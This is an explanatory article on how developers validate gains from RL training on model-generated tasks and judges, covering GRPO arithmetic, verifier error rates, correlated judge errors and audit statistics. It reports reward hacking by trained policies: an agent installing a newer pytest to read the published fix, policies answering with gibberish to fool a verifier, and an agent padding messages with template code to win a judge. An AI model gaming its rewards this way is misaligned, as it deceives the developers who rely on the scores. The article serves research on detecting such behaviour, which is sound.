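# Validating capability gains in models trained on machine-generated rewards and environments

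## What does it mean to validate a gain when machines write the tasks and the rewards?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes behaviour like the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first used the method to fit a model's answers to human preferences. They now also use it to improve mathematical reasoning, programming and the use of software tools.

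Such training needs many tasks, and people are slow to write and grade them, so developers have begun to use language models for both. One model writes a problem or builds a small software environment with a task to complete. Another model, or a program written by a model, decides whether an attempt succeeded. *Agent-R²* (2026) trains a small model to produce documents and spreadsheets. Its assignments, reference files and grading criteria are all synthetic, and a judge model uses the criteria to score each attempt.

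When a training run raises a model's score, validating the gain means finding out whether the model can now do more of what its designers wanted or whether the score rose for some other reason.

### One step of training

Suppose a generator model has built a mock online shop, with a database of orders and a few functions for changing them. It has also written a task, "exchange the shoes in this order for a larger size", and a check that inspects the database afterwards. The model being trained, called the policy, attempts the task eight times, and the attempts differ because it picks its words partly at random. The check gives 1 to an attempt that leaves the database as expected and 0 to any other. Suppose two attempts pass.

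The training procedure now has to turn eight scores into a change in the model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made popular, compares each attempt with the others in its group. The "advantage" of attempt *i* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is the reward of that attempt, μ the average reward of the group and σ the standard deviation. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, write σ as the square root of the average squared distance from μ. With two rewards of 1 and six of 0, μ is 0.25. The squared distances add up to 2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625 = 1.5, an eighth of that is 0.1875, and σ is 0.433. Each passing attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. GRPO raises the probability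 of every word in the two passing attempts and lowers it for the other six, within limits on how far a single update may move the policy.

Only the scores enter the formula. If one of the two passing attempts sent the shoes back for a refund, and the check missed the difference, that attempt gets the same +1.73 as the real exchange. The error also lowers the real exchange's advantage, which would have been +2.65 as the only success among eight. When all eight attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task.

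Dividing by σ makes advantages larger on questions where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. The +2.65 of a lone success is the largest advantage that a group of eight can produce with rewards of 0 and 1. On a task well beyond the policy's ability, a lone success is also the kind most likely to be a checking error. Some versions of the method omit the division. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a variant for coding tasks that starts from the reward minus the group average, which would give +0.75 and −0.25 here. In the same report, one update uses 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts each, or about 25,000 attempts, and no person reads them all.

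### What assigns the reward

The shop's database check is one example of a verifier, which is whatever assigns the reward. For mathematics, the usual verifier is an answer checker, a program that extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a stored one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, mentions a checker that compares characters and so wrongly treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. For programming, a test suite runs the submitted code and checks its behavior. An LLM judge is a language model that reads the response and gives a verdict, with or without a reference answer. A rubric judge is an LLM judge that scores the response against a rubric, a list of weighted written criteria, and the reward is the total score.

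DeepSeek-R1's developers used only answer checkers and tests for reasoning tasks, because they had seen policies exploit learned reward models in large training runs. By the end of the same year, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) described a generative model that scored search answers against rubrics. The method changed because tasks like writing a research summary have no single right answer for a program to check. Training on them requires some kind of judge, and people cannot read 25,000 attempts per update.

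Developers also combine verifiers. For some of its coding tasks, MiMo-V2.6 multiplies the test result, 0 or 1, by two rubric scores, one for the quality of the code and one for the way the agent worked. The rubric scores can therefore separate better from worse programs among those that pass the tests, but a program that fails still gets 0.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, rank these signals from most to least reliable: formal proof checkers, tests, learned judges, and a model's confidence in its own answer. In the 1,250 papers they collected, self-improvement looked strongest where the signal ranked highest, though they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. The more reliable signals cover fewer tasks, and very few of the jobs people want done have a proof checker.

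### What a machine-made task consists of

The simplest machine-made task is a written problem with an answer attached. An environment asks more of its author. Li and colleagues define it as a system with a hidden state, a set of actions that can change the state, observations that the agent receives in return, and a reward. (An agent, in this literature, is a language model that works through a task in several steps by calling tools.)

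*Agent World Model* (2026) builds environments out of code. Its pipeline starts with a scenario and a set of tasks, designs a database to support them, and fills it with invented records. It then generates Python tools that let an agent read or change the records, and finally the logic that decides whether each task succeeded. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers used an automatic agent to create 1,827 environments, each with its own tools, tasks and solutions.

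Other environments have no such code, and a language model generates the result of each action instead. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) trains small models in simulated environments, with rubrics as the reward, on loosely specified tasks such as writing a weekly family newsletter for an elderly resident. A simulator can generate nearly any situation, but it can also contradict what it reported five steps earlier. With a database, repeating a query returns the same record, and a developer can inspect the database afterwards.

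In self-play, the model being trained, or a copy of it, sets the tasks that the model then tries to solve. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025), a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, explored a set of tools, wrote tasks and the code to check them, and trained on its own successful attempts.

Li and colleagues divide environment quality into correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity to the real setting. They find that researchers have worked out how to evaluate correctness but have done much less on the other three.

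### Two ways for a verifier to be wrong

A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Zhou and colleagues found both in their mock shop. An agent that returned an order when the customer wanted an exchange could still receive a reward of 1. Another agent received 0 for failing to return order #W000001, which did not exist. The task was faulty, so no behaviour could have earned the reward.

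The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that a verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that it rejects. The two rates have different denominators, which matters when most responses are wrong. If a policy is right 10% of the time and the verifier has an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 10%, then out of 1,000 responses the verifier accepts 90 of the 100 correct ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones. A third of all rewards go to wrong responses, although the verifier errs on only 55 of the 1,000 responses.

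Both definitions also assume that somebody has decided what "correct" means. Gupta and Joshi note that this is a choice. A right answer that the policy reached through faulty steps counts as a false positive only if the designer wants valid reasoning as well as a right answer.

### Why the tasks and the grades no longer check each other

When people have written the problems and worked out the answers, a developer can test a doubtful judge against the answer key, because the key comes from outside the system. If a model supplies the rubric or the expected answer instead, the developer has nothing independent to compare the reward with. Errors that an outside check would have exposed then become, as Gupta and Joshi put it, "systematic by construction".

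A generator can at least check its own work for consistency. Zhou and colleagues required each task to come with an example solution that passed its check and three failure cases that did not. Only 5.2% of the tasks that Llama-3.1-8B proposed passed this filter. One of the researchers read 50 attempts at the surviving tasks and found no false positives but a large share of false negatives, mostly because the instructions left out something necessary ("Help me return one of my latest orders", without saying which order). Filters like these catch tasks whose parts disagree, but not a misunderstanding shared by the instruction, the solution and the check.

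A second model might catch it if it doesn't share the misunderstanding, but the evidence suggests that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Pairs of accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than pairs of weak ones, even when the models came from different companies. When one model graded the others, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their mistakes as correct wherever it would have made the same mistake.

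*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same thing in newer judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged which response was better in the same 400 pairs. They were right 92% of the time on average, but all three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. By the paper's measure, their three votes carried about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. The paper does not identify the cause. Some of the overlap could come from wrong labels in the benchmark, since accurate judges would all be marked wrong on a mislabelled pair. Frontier judges shared far fewer errors with small open models, so a panel that mixes the two provides more independent evidence. On these pairs, though, the three frontier judges still gave the more accurate majority vote.

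Both experiments used fixed sets of questions, and neither followed a model through training, but the same kind of error could easily carry over into training. If the generator and the judge get a refund rule wrong in the same way, GRPO will reinforce attempts that follow the wrong rule and suppress those that follow the right one. The training reward will rise as smoothly as if the policy had learned the right rule. Chen and colleagues call the extreme case, where one set of weights both produces and grades the answers, a self-confirming loop. They cite work in which rewards tied to the model's confidence reinforced its most confident errors.

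### Five explanations of a rising score

The hoped-for explanation is that the policy has become better at tasks it has never seen. Four others compete with it.

The policy may exploit the verifier. In one case from MiMo-V2.6, an agent had to repair a bug in pytest, a testing tool, and instead installed a newer release of pytest to read the published fix. The resulting code could pass the tests, and a grader who saw only the code would have found nothing wrong. A trusted regrading therefore sometimes has to check the agent's actions as well as its result.

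If the tasks are faulty or narrow, the policy can solve them without exploiting flaws in the reward and still gain little capability. When Zhou and colleagues trained on 200 tasks, more attempts per task raised success on those tasks but slightly lowered it on outside tests. With 800 tasks, more attempts raised success on both.

A model's test score, as distinct from its training reward, may rise because the model recalls answers from its earlier training data, which often contain public benchmarks. Random rewards have raised some models' scores on an old mathematics test, and recall is one of the disputed explanations.

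The policy may instead be using an ability it already had more reliably. Researchers check for this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten has a pass@1 of 10%, but its pass@32 is already 97%. Training that raises pass@1 to 80% makes the model far more useful, but the model could already solve the problem.

These explanations predict different results when someone repeats the measurement under other conditions.

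| Explanation | A trusted grader rescores the same attempts | New tasks, written and graded independently | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better ability on new tasks | Gain holds | Gain holds | The policy solves problems that the starting model misses even in many attempts |
| Exploitation of the verifier | Gain shrinks or disappears | Gain disappears | Many attempts share a trick that suits this verifier |
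| Faulty or narrow tasks | Gain holds on the sound tasks | Gain disappears | Reading the tasks turns up errors or near-copies |
| Recall of test answers | Gain holds, since the answers are right | Gain disappears on questions newer than the training data | The model can complete a test question from its opening words |
| More reliable use of an existing ability | Gain holds | Gain holds | The starting model catches up when it may try many times |

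A gain can have several explanations at once. If a model gains 20 points, regrading its answers with a trusted grader might remove 6 of them, testing it on fresh questions might remove another 5, and part of the remaining 9 might come from improved reliability. Careful validation therefore usually divides the gain among explanations rather than giving a yes or no.

Whether a gain is "genuine" therefore depends on the stated range of tasks, and is a matter of degree. In the self-play experiment of Zhou and colleagues, a model trained in four environments was tested on tasks that other people had written for those same environments. Its average success rate rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. More than half of that improvement came from web browsing, which rose from 16.2% to 44.9%, while airline booking rose only from 2.5% to 4.2%. Zhou and colleagues also report that the model mostly learned skills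 specific to each environment. Their result supports the claim that the model got better at unseen tasks in familiar environments, though by very different amounts. To claim that it became a better agent in general, they would have had to show a gain in environments where it had never trained.

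## How accurate is a machine judge, and how is that measured?

An audit of a judge compares its verdicts with trusted labels on a sample of responses. Gupta and Joshi recommend sampling the outputs of the model being trained, at both the start and end of training. They recommend reporting either the false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) separately, or J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two rates, with an interval. J is 1 for a judge that never errs and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong responses equally often. Almost all the error rates in their survey come from fixed sets of responses, and a judge may be more or less accurate on the outputs of a model in training.

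### Running an audit

The developer saves a copy of the policy, draws prompts at random from the training tasks, and generates responses with the settings used in training. The developer then runs the verifier exactly as training runs it, because small differences in configuration can change its verdicts substantially. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, which were all mathematically identical to the reference. People then label each of the sampled responses without seeing the verifier's verdict. A stronger model can do the labelling if people have checked its labels first.

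Suppose the sample has 400 responses, of which 120 are correct and 280 wrong. The judge rejects 12 of the correct ones and accepts 56 of the wrong ones, so FNR is 10% and FPR is 20%. The usual 95% interval for a rate r is

r ± 1.96 √(r(1 − r) / n)

where n is the number of responses in that rate's own denominator. This gives 10% ± 5.4 points for FNR and 20% ± 4.7 points for FPR. J is 0.70 ± 0.07.

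The intervals widen quickly when one kind of response is rare. If only 5% of the policy's responses are correct, a sample of 400 contains 20 correct ones. If the judge rejects 2 of those 20, the result is consistent with an FNR from about 3% to 30%. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, avoided this by picking eight responses per problem, four correct and four wrong where possible, which they could do because every problem had a known answer.

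A developer also learns less from several attempts at the same prompt than from the same number of attempts at different prompts. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight attempts at one prompt, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. At that correlation, eight attempts carry about as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones, so 400 prompts with one response each make a much better sample than 50 prompts with eight responses each.

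Auditing only the rejected responses takes less work. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model to recheck a random fraction of the responses that a rule checker had rejected, and repeated this throughout training. Suppose the checker accepts 300 responses and rejects 700, and the second model rechecks 70 of the rejected ones and overturns 5. Since 70 is a tenth of the rejections, the estimated total is 50 false negatives, which gives a false negative rate of 50 / (300 + 50), or about 14%. The method assumes that the second model is right and that everything the checker accepted was correct. Both assumptions are tolerable for a rule checker with very few false positives, but the method cannot measure the false positive rate.

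### Why plain agreement misleads

Many papers report how often a judge agrees with the trusted labels. If p is the share of responses that are correct,

agreement = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)(1 − FPR)

and the result depends on p as much as on the judge. When 90% of responses are wrong, a judge that rejects everything agrees with the labels 90% of the time. Two less extreme judges show how the ranking can come out backwards.

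| | FPR | FNR | J | Agreement when 10% of responses are correct | Agreement when 90% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 5% | 60% | 0.35 | 89.5% | 45.5% |
| Judge B | 12% | 5% | 0.83 | 88.7% | 94.3% |

Judge A rejects most correct work, yet it scores slightly higher than Judge B on agreement when the policy rarely succeeds. Training is supposed to raise the policy's success rate, p, so a judge's agreement can change a lot even if its error rates stay the same.

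Zhou, Xu and colleagues instead report balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive rate (1 − FNR) and the true-negative rate (1 − FPR). It equals (1 + J) / 2, so a judge that rejects everything scores 50%. Precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, has the same weakness as agreement because it also depends on p. Recall (1 − FNR) does not depend on p, but it leaves out false positives.

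### From the judged pass rate to the true one

The judged pass rate q is the share of responses that the judge accepts. It has two parts, the correct responses that get through and the wrong ones that get through:

q = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p) FPR = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) p = FPR + J × p

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − FPR) / J

Cai and colleagues derive the same relation for a single reward. They require J to be above zero, since at J = 0 the verdict carries no information about correctness. Dividing by a small positive J magnifies every error in q.

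If FPR and FNR stay constant, FPR cancels when the developer subtracts the score before training from the score after it, and the judged gain is J times the true gain. With J at 0.7, a true gain of 10 points is measured as 7. A judge with stable error rates therefore understates progress, and the judged score can rise without any true gain only if those rates change.

Suppose the policy's true pass rate is 30% at both the start and end of training. FNR stays at 10%, but FPR rises from 20% to 40% because the policy's wrong answers have become more convincing to the judge.

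- At the start J is 0.7, and the judged pass rate is 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 41%.
- At the end J is 0.5, and the judged pass rate is 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 55%.
- A developer who corrects the final score with the error rates from the start gets (0.55 − 0.20) / 0.7 = 50%.

The uncorrected scores show a false gain of 14 points. The outdated correction divides that gain by 0.7, which increases it to 20 points. With the error rates from the end of training, the same formula gives the correct value, (0.55 − 0.40) / 0.5 = 30%.

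The false negative rate (FNR) can also drift. For example, a rule checker might reject 22% of correct answers at first but only 5% later, because the policy has learned the format the checker requires. If the policy's true accuracy stayed at 60% throughout, its measured accuracy would still rise from 47% to 57%.

The equation for q holds for any set of responses, provided the error rates come from that set. It can give the wrong q when a developer applies those rates to different responses. Correcting individual rewards requires a stronger assumption, which Cai and colleagues state, that the error rates do not vary from one response to another. In the example's first audit, their correction changes the reward of an accepted response from 1 to (1 − 0.20) / 0.7 = 1.14 and that of a rejected one from 0 to −0.29. On average, the corrected rewards equal the true reward. Correcting the rewards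 before GRPO compares them within a group would not change its advantages, because the correction shifts and rescales every reward alike. Cai and colleagues therefore apply it after that comparison.

### Measured error rates

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training datasets and collected 8,000 responses from several models. They ran three common checkers on the responses of one strong open model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but average recall, the share of correct answers accepted, was only 86%, and it fell to 78% on the hardest dataset. On a set of general science questions, recall was below 60%.

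In this experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing it with the stored answer. As a check, two people independently labelled 1,000 examples. GPT-4o's agreement with them was 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. That is reassuring, but GPT-4o and the people only had to judge whether a response matched the stored answer, which is fairly easy. If the stored answer is wrong, they will all mark a response that repeats the error as correct. When a model wrote the stored answers, a developer has to audit them separately.

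LLM judges tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report 10.4% false negatives and no false positives for a rule checker, and 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives for an LLM verifier. J is therefore about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the LLM. If a policy's true accuracy on these problems rose from 30% to 60% and the error rates held, its measured accuracy would rise from 27% to 54% with the checker and from 49% to 64% with the LLM. The LLM verifier would give higher scores than the checker both before and after the improvement, but would show only about half of the true gain.

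One reward model in the same survey was an exception to this tendency, accepting only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. Researchers had created the wrong responses by corrupting correct answers, and such errors may be easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes.

An audit of ordinary responses can also miss errors that nobody has triggered yet. Huang and colleagues wrote fake answers to 471 problems in thirteen styles, such as a lone "{", meaningless text, or an opening that claims the answer is correct, and counted how often each verifier accepted them. Fine-tuning one small verifier on labelled examples had raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on difficult cases that a rule checker had rejected. But it also made the verifier easier to fool, and the share of fake answers with a misleading opening that it accepted rose from 21.7%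 to 35%. Another verifier, xVerify-3B-Ia, which gives a verdict without writing out reasoning, accepted at most about 1% of the main kinds of fake answer.

The same difference appeared when Huang and colleagues used these verifiers in training. At each saved copy of the policy, they sampled 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o rescore the responses. With the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's score after about 450 steps, as the policy learned to answer with single symbols or gibberish. With xVerify-3B-Ia, the gap stayed below 0.004. Accuracy on the labelled examples alone would have made the fine-tuned verifier look better than the model it started from.

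### What changes when the policy improves

Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested how verification depends on the model that wrote the response. Fifteen models, from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, solved about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in everyday language. Each model then judged responses from all fifteen without seeing the correct answers. Verifiers caught a far smaller share of the errors made by strong models than of those made by weak ones. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier's true-negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the generator got stronger, so the share of wrong responses it accepted (its FPR) rose from 32% to 83%.

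If one judge drifted that far during a training run, while its FNR stayed at 10% and the true pass rate stayed at 30%, the judged pass rate would climb from 49% to 85%. J would drop from 0.58 to 0.07, and any correction would mean dividing by that near-zero J.

The difficulty of the problems that strong models get wrong is probably not the main reason their errors are harder to detect, since Zhou, Xu and colleagues found no consistent relation between a problem's difficulty and the true-negative rate. Difficulty did affect the false-negative rate (FNR), the share of correct responses that verifiers reject. Gupta and Joshi found that it was 49.0% on the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% on the easiest. A developer who gives the policy harder tasks as it improves will therefore change the FNR too.

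The experiment compared different models rather than following a single policy through training, and its verifiers had no reference answer. Gupta and Joshi treat the same drift in verifiers with a reference answer as a hypothesis. Huang and colleagues offer some support for it in the case of false negatives, because their rule checkers had lower recall on responses from stronger models. Neither experiment shows how large the drift will be in a particular run, so a second audit at the end of training is hard to avoid.

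### Asking several judges

Frontier models share many errors, which limits how much a majority vote among them can reduce the need for human labels. The vote would become more accurate with every added judge if each judge were right more often than not and their errors were independent. The previous section showed shared errors in a panel of three, and larger panels have the same problem.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families label 1,000 sentence pairs. They had to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. The trusted label was the majority view of 100 human annotators. For each pair of judges, Kohli computed the correlation between their errors and put the average, φ, into a formula from survey statistics:

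effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) φ)

With k = 9 judges and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18, with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. Adding more such judges cannot raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. A simulation of independent judges with the same individual accuracy, which allowed for some items being harder than others, predicted about 94%. More complex ways of combining the votes, including some that used the correct labels to set the weights, closed at most 11% of this gap. The best single judge was right 71.8% of the time, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if the judges were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

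These were language puzzles on which people often disagree, and Kohli chose a third of them for high disagreement, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. Human annotators were not fully independent on the same items either, with 5.79 effective votes. The numbers could differ when judges assess a policy's proofs or programs. However, on a benchmark where judges choose the better of two responses, the panel again had 2.0 effective votes.

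Shared errors also distort an audit when a model supplies the trusted labels. Suppose a judge accepts 140 of 700 wrong responses, a true FPR of 20%, and the labelling model mislabels half of those 140 as correct. The audit then counts 70 false positives among 630 responses labelled wrong, for a measured FPR of 11%. This distortion matters most for judges without an answer key, such as rubric judges, which researchers have compared with panels of frontier models.

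### How the Gaia2 developers tested their verifier

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which an agent uses email, calendar, shopping and other apps on a simulated phone. People wrote the tasks and, for each one, the shortest sequence of state-changing actions that completes it. The verifier ignores what the agent reads and compares only its changes with this reference sequence. Identifiers, such as which email the agent replied to, must match exactly. A language model judges whether free text, such as the body of a message, is equivalent to the reference. The verifier also checks that the actions happened in an allowed order and, if the task requires it, at the right time.

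The developers first tested the verifier on altered copies of the reference sequences. They made some changes that should keep a sequence valid and others that should make it invalid, then checked that the verifier's verdict matched each time. Under the verifier's rules, swapping two actions that do not depend on each other should make no difference, while replying to a different email should mean failure. These tests need no human labelling beyond the reference itself, and a developer can rerun them after every change to the verifier. Froger and colleagues point out that the tests catch only mistakes somebody anticipated, and that an altered reference may not resemble anything a real agent would do.

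They therefore also labelled 450 real attempts by hand. For comparison, they gave a language model the agent's actions and all the criteria in a single prompt and asked it for a verdict.

| | Agreement | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2 verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Language model alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The three figures for the language model imply that about 31% of the attempts succeeded and that it accepted roughly a third of the failures, so its J is about 0.5. The Gaia2 verifier's figures imply an FPR below 1% and a J of about 0.95. Both verifiers used Llama 3.3 70B, so the improvement came from splitting the judgement into narrow questions and leaving the exact comparisons to code. Replacing Llama with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 lowered the Gaia2 verifier's recall to 0.89. The developers had adjusted the prompts for Llama, and an audit of a judge applies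 only to the model and prompts tested.

Neither test revealed the most instructive failure, which appeared when the developers used an early version of the verifier as the reward in training. The agent learned to fill its messages with fragments of increasingly complicated template code. These messages contained no information for the user, but the code caused the judging model to accept them wrongly. Adding a check on message style stopped the exploit in later runs. The altered references could not have exposed it because nobody had thought of such a message beforehand.

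### What human labels cost and how far they stretch

In the example with a true pass rate of 30%, measuring an FPR of 20% to within 2 points requires about 1,540 wrong responses, or 2,200 responses in total. If a person needs five minutes for each, the work takes more than 180 hours, and the audit at the end of training takes the same time again. A long agent attempt may take far longer to read than a mathematics answer.

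Detecting a large drift in the judge takes far fewer labels than correcting for it. With 100 labelled responses from the start of training and 100 from the end, about 70 of them wrong in each set, a rise in the false positive rate from 20% to 40% would be measured as 20 ± 15 points. That is too imprecise for a correction, but it is enough to show a developer that the 14-point gain may be false.

Statisticians also have ways to combine a few human labels with many machine labels. The simplest is to measure the judge's average error on the responses that people labelled and subtract it from the judge's average score on all the responses. Suppose the judge accepts 55% of 10,000 responses at the end of training. People label a random 400 of them and find that 30% are correct, while the judge accepted 55% of the same 400. The judge's average error is then 25 percentage points, so the estimated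 share of correct responses is 55 − 25 = 30%. This estimate doesn't depend on outdated error rates, because the labels come from the policy's current responses.

The estimate is unbiased, but in this case the machine labels make it worse. Its margin of error is about ±5.0 points, and the 400 human labels alone would have given ±4.5. The judge errs so often that its mistakes add more noise than its 10,000 verdicts remove. A better method gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less reliable. With the best possible weight and an unlimited supply of machine labels, the share of human labels that a developer can save is

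J² × p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))

The saving is 43% with the judge at the start of training, when J is 0.7, and 21% at the end, when J is 0.5. A verifier as accurate as Gaia2's, with a false positive rate of 0.5% and a false negative rate of 5%, would save about 91%.

Statistical methods can only partly replace trusted labels. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no such method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. A developer training a frontier model may have no judge more capable than the model itself. Gaia2's verifier avoids this problem by using reference solutions that people wrote, but model-written tasks lack such solutions.

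## Which judge errors corrupt training, and which only slow it?

Random judge errors mostly slow training, but a flaw that the policy can learn to trigger may halt progress or destroy ability the policy already had, even if the flaw rarely appears at the start. The difference comes from how GRPO turns rewards into updates.

### What group comparison does to random errors

Suppose the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is correct. A correct response then earns 1 − FNR on average, and a wrong one earns FPR. If a share p of the policy's responses is correct, the average reward is FPR + J × p, where J is 1 − FPR − FNR as before. GRPO subtracts this average from every reward, which leaves

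correct response: (1 − FNR) − (FPR + J × p) = J × (1 − p)

wrong response: FPR − (FPR + J × p) = −J × p

FPR now affects the update only through J. With an FPR of 20%, an FNR of 10% and a true pass rate of 30%, correct responses score 0.49 above the average and wrong ones 0.21 below it. With a perfect judge, they would score 0.70 above and 0.30 below. The update still points in the right direction on average, but is only 0.7 times as large.

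GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(q(1 − q)), where q is the judged pass rate. In the example, this makes the gap between correct and wrong responses 1.42, compared with 2.18 for a perfect judge, which is a slightly larger proportional loss than before the division. On hard tasks, false positives do more damage than false negatives because there are so many wrong responses for the judge to accept. If only 5% of responses are correct, a perfect judge gives a gap of 4.59, and the judge from the example gives 1.65. Swapping that judge's error rates, to an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, leaves J at 0.7 but raises the gap to 2.05.

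In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled how J affects a whole training run. They treat the policy as choosing among recurring ways of reasoning, some good and some bad, and calculate how the share of bad ones changes. When J is positive, that share shrinks, and J determines how fast. When J is zero, correct and wrong responses receive the same average reward, and the policy drifts. When J is negative, the judge accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones, so training drives out the correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that experiments on code generation agreed with this analysis, though false positives lowered scores more than false negatives did at the same J. At a J of 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

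Random errors like these waste computing time but are unlikely to produce a false claim of progress. Their rates stay constant, which makes the measured gain smaller than the real one.

### Training on flipped rewards

Researchers can test this tolerance by deliberately corrupting a good verifier. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. They reversed the rewards on a random share of the problems, so that every correct response to those problems got 0 and every wrong one got 1. With 40% of problems reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. With 50% reversed, the model failed to learn.

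Both results fit the theory, since J is 0.2 at 40% and zero at 50%. But the fit is loose, partly because the experiment used PPO, an older method that estimates the expected reward with a second model rather than by comparing a group of answers. Another reason, which Gupta and Joshi point out, is that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of the problems. J was still 0.4, so under the theory the model should only have learned more slowly.

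Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen's stronger reasoning before training. They suspect that a wrong answer often follows useful reasoning, so rewarding it still helps. To test this, they stopped checking answers and instead rewarded Qwen for using stock phrases that tend to accompany careful reasoning. Accuracy still reached 70.21%, then declined because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space to answer. Since a reward that ignores correctness can bring this model to 70% on this test, reaching 72% under noisy rewards is weak evidence that noise is harmless in general.

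How errors are distributed within a group also matters. Lv and colleagues argued that flipping individual responses would merely make the reward sparser. In a later coding experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, flipping whole groups at rates up to 15% lowered performance by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. One possible reason is that when all eight responses in a group are wrong, flipping the whole group leaves their rewards equal, so the policy learns nothing from them. Flipping only one gives that wrong response the largest advantage the group can produce.

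Nor does "slower" always mean that the policy gets there in the end. In another experiment in the survey, random flips cost between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Training there had a fixed length and included a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Under such a penalty, the analysis by Rad and colleagues predicts that the policy settles at a level that depends on J, so extra training may not close the gap. (Restoring a standard limit on the size of updates recovered about 6 points, which suggests that the set-up caused some of the damage.)

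For open-ended questions, Lv and colleagues compared learned reward models that picked the better of two responses 85%, 75% and 65% of the time. The policy trained with the 85% model beat the one trained with the 75% model by a net 4% of comparisons, and the one trained with the 65% model by about 25%. Accuracy may not be the whole cause, because the weakest reward model also gave nearly everything a middling score, which left the policy less to learn from.

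A model that writes tasks can easily produce wrong answer keys. When a problem's stored answer is wrong, the checker rejects every correct response and accepts those that repeat the mistake. J is negative for that problem even if it is high for the dataset. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the wrong keys were the trained model's own mistakes, the answers it was already most inclined to give. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. A correction for random noise failed even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

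### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

A random error occurs regardless of what the response looks like. A systematic error depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a particular word, so the policy can learn to trigger or avoid it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two on a task where every true answer is known, adding and subtracting decimal numbers (e.g. 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756). For each run, they built one deliberate flaw into an exact checker and used it to grade the model's answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, then tested them on 500 new problems using the checker without the flaw.

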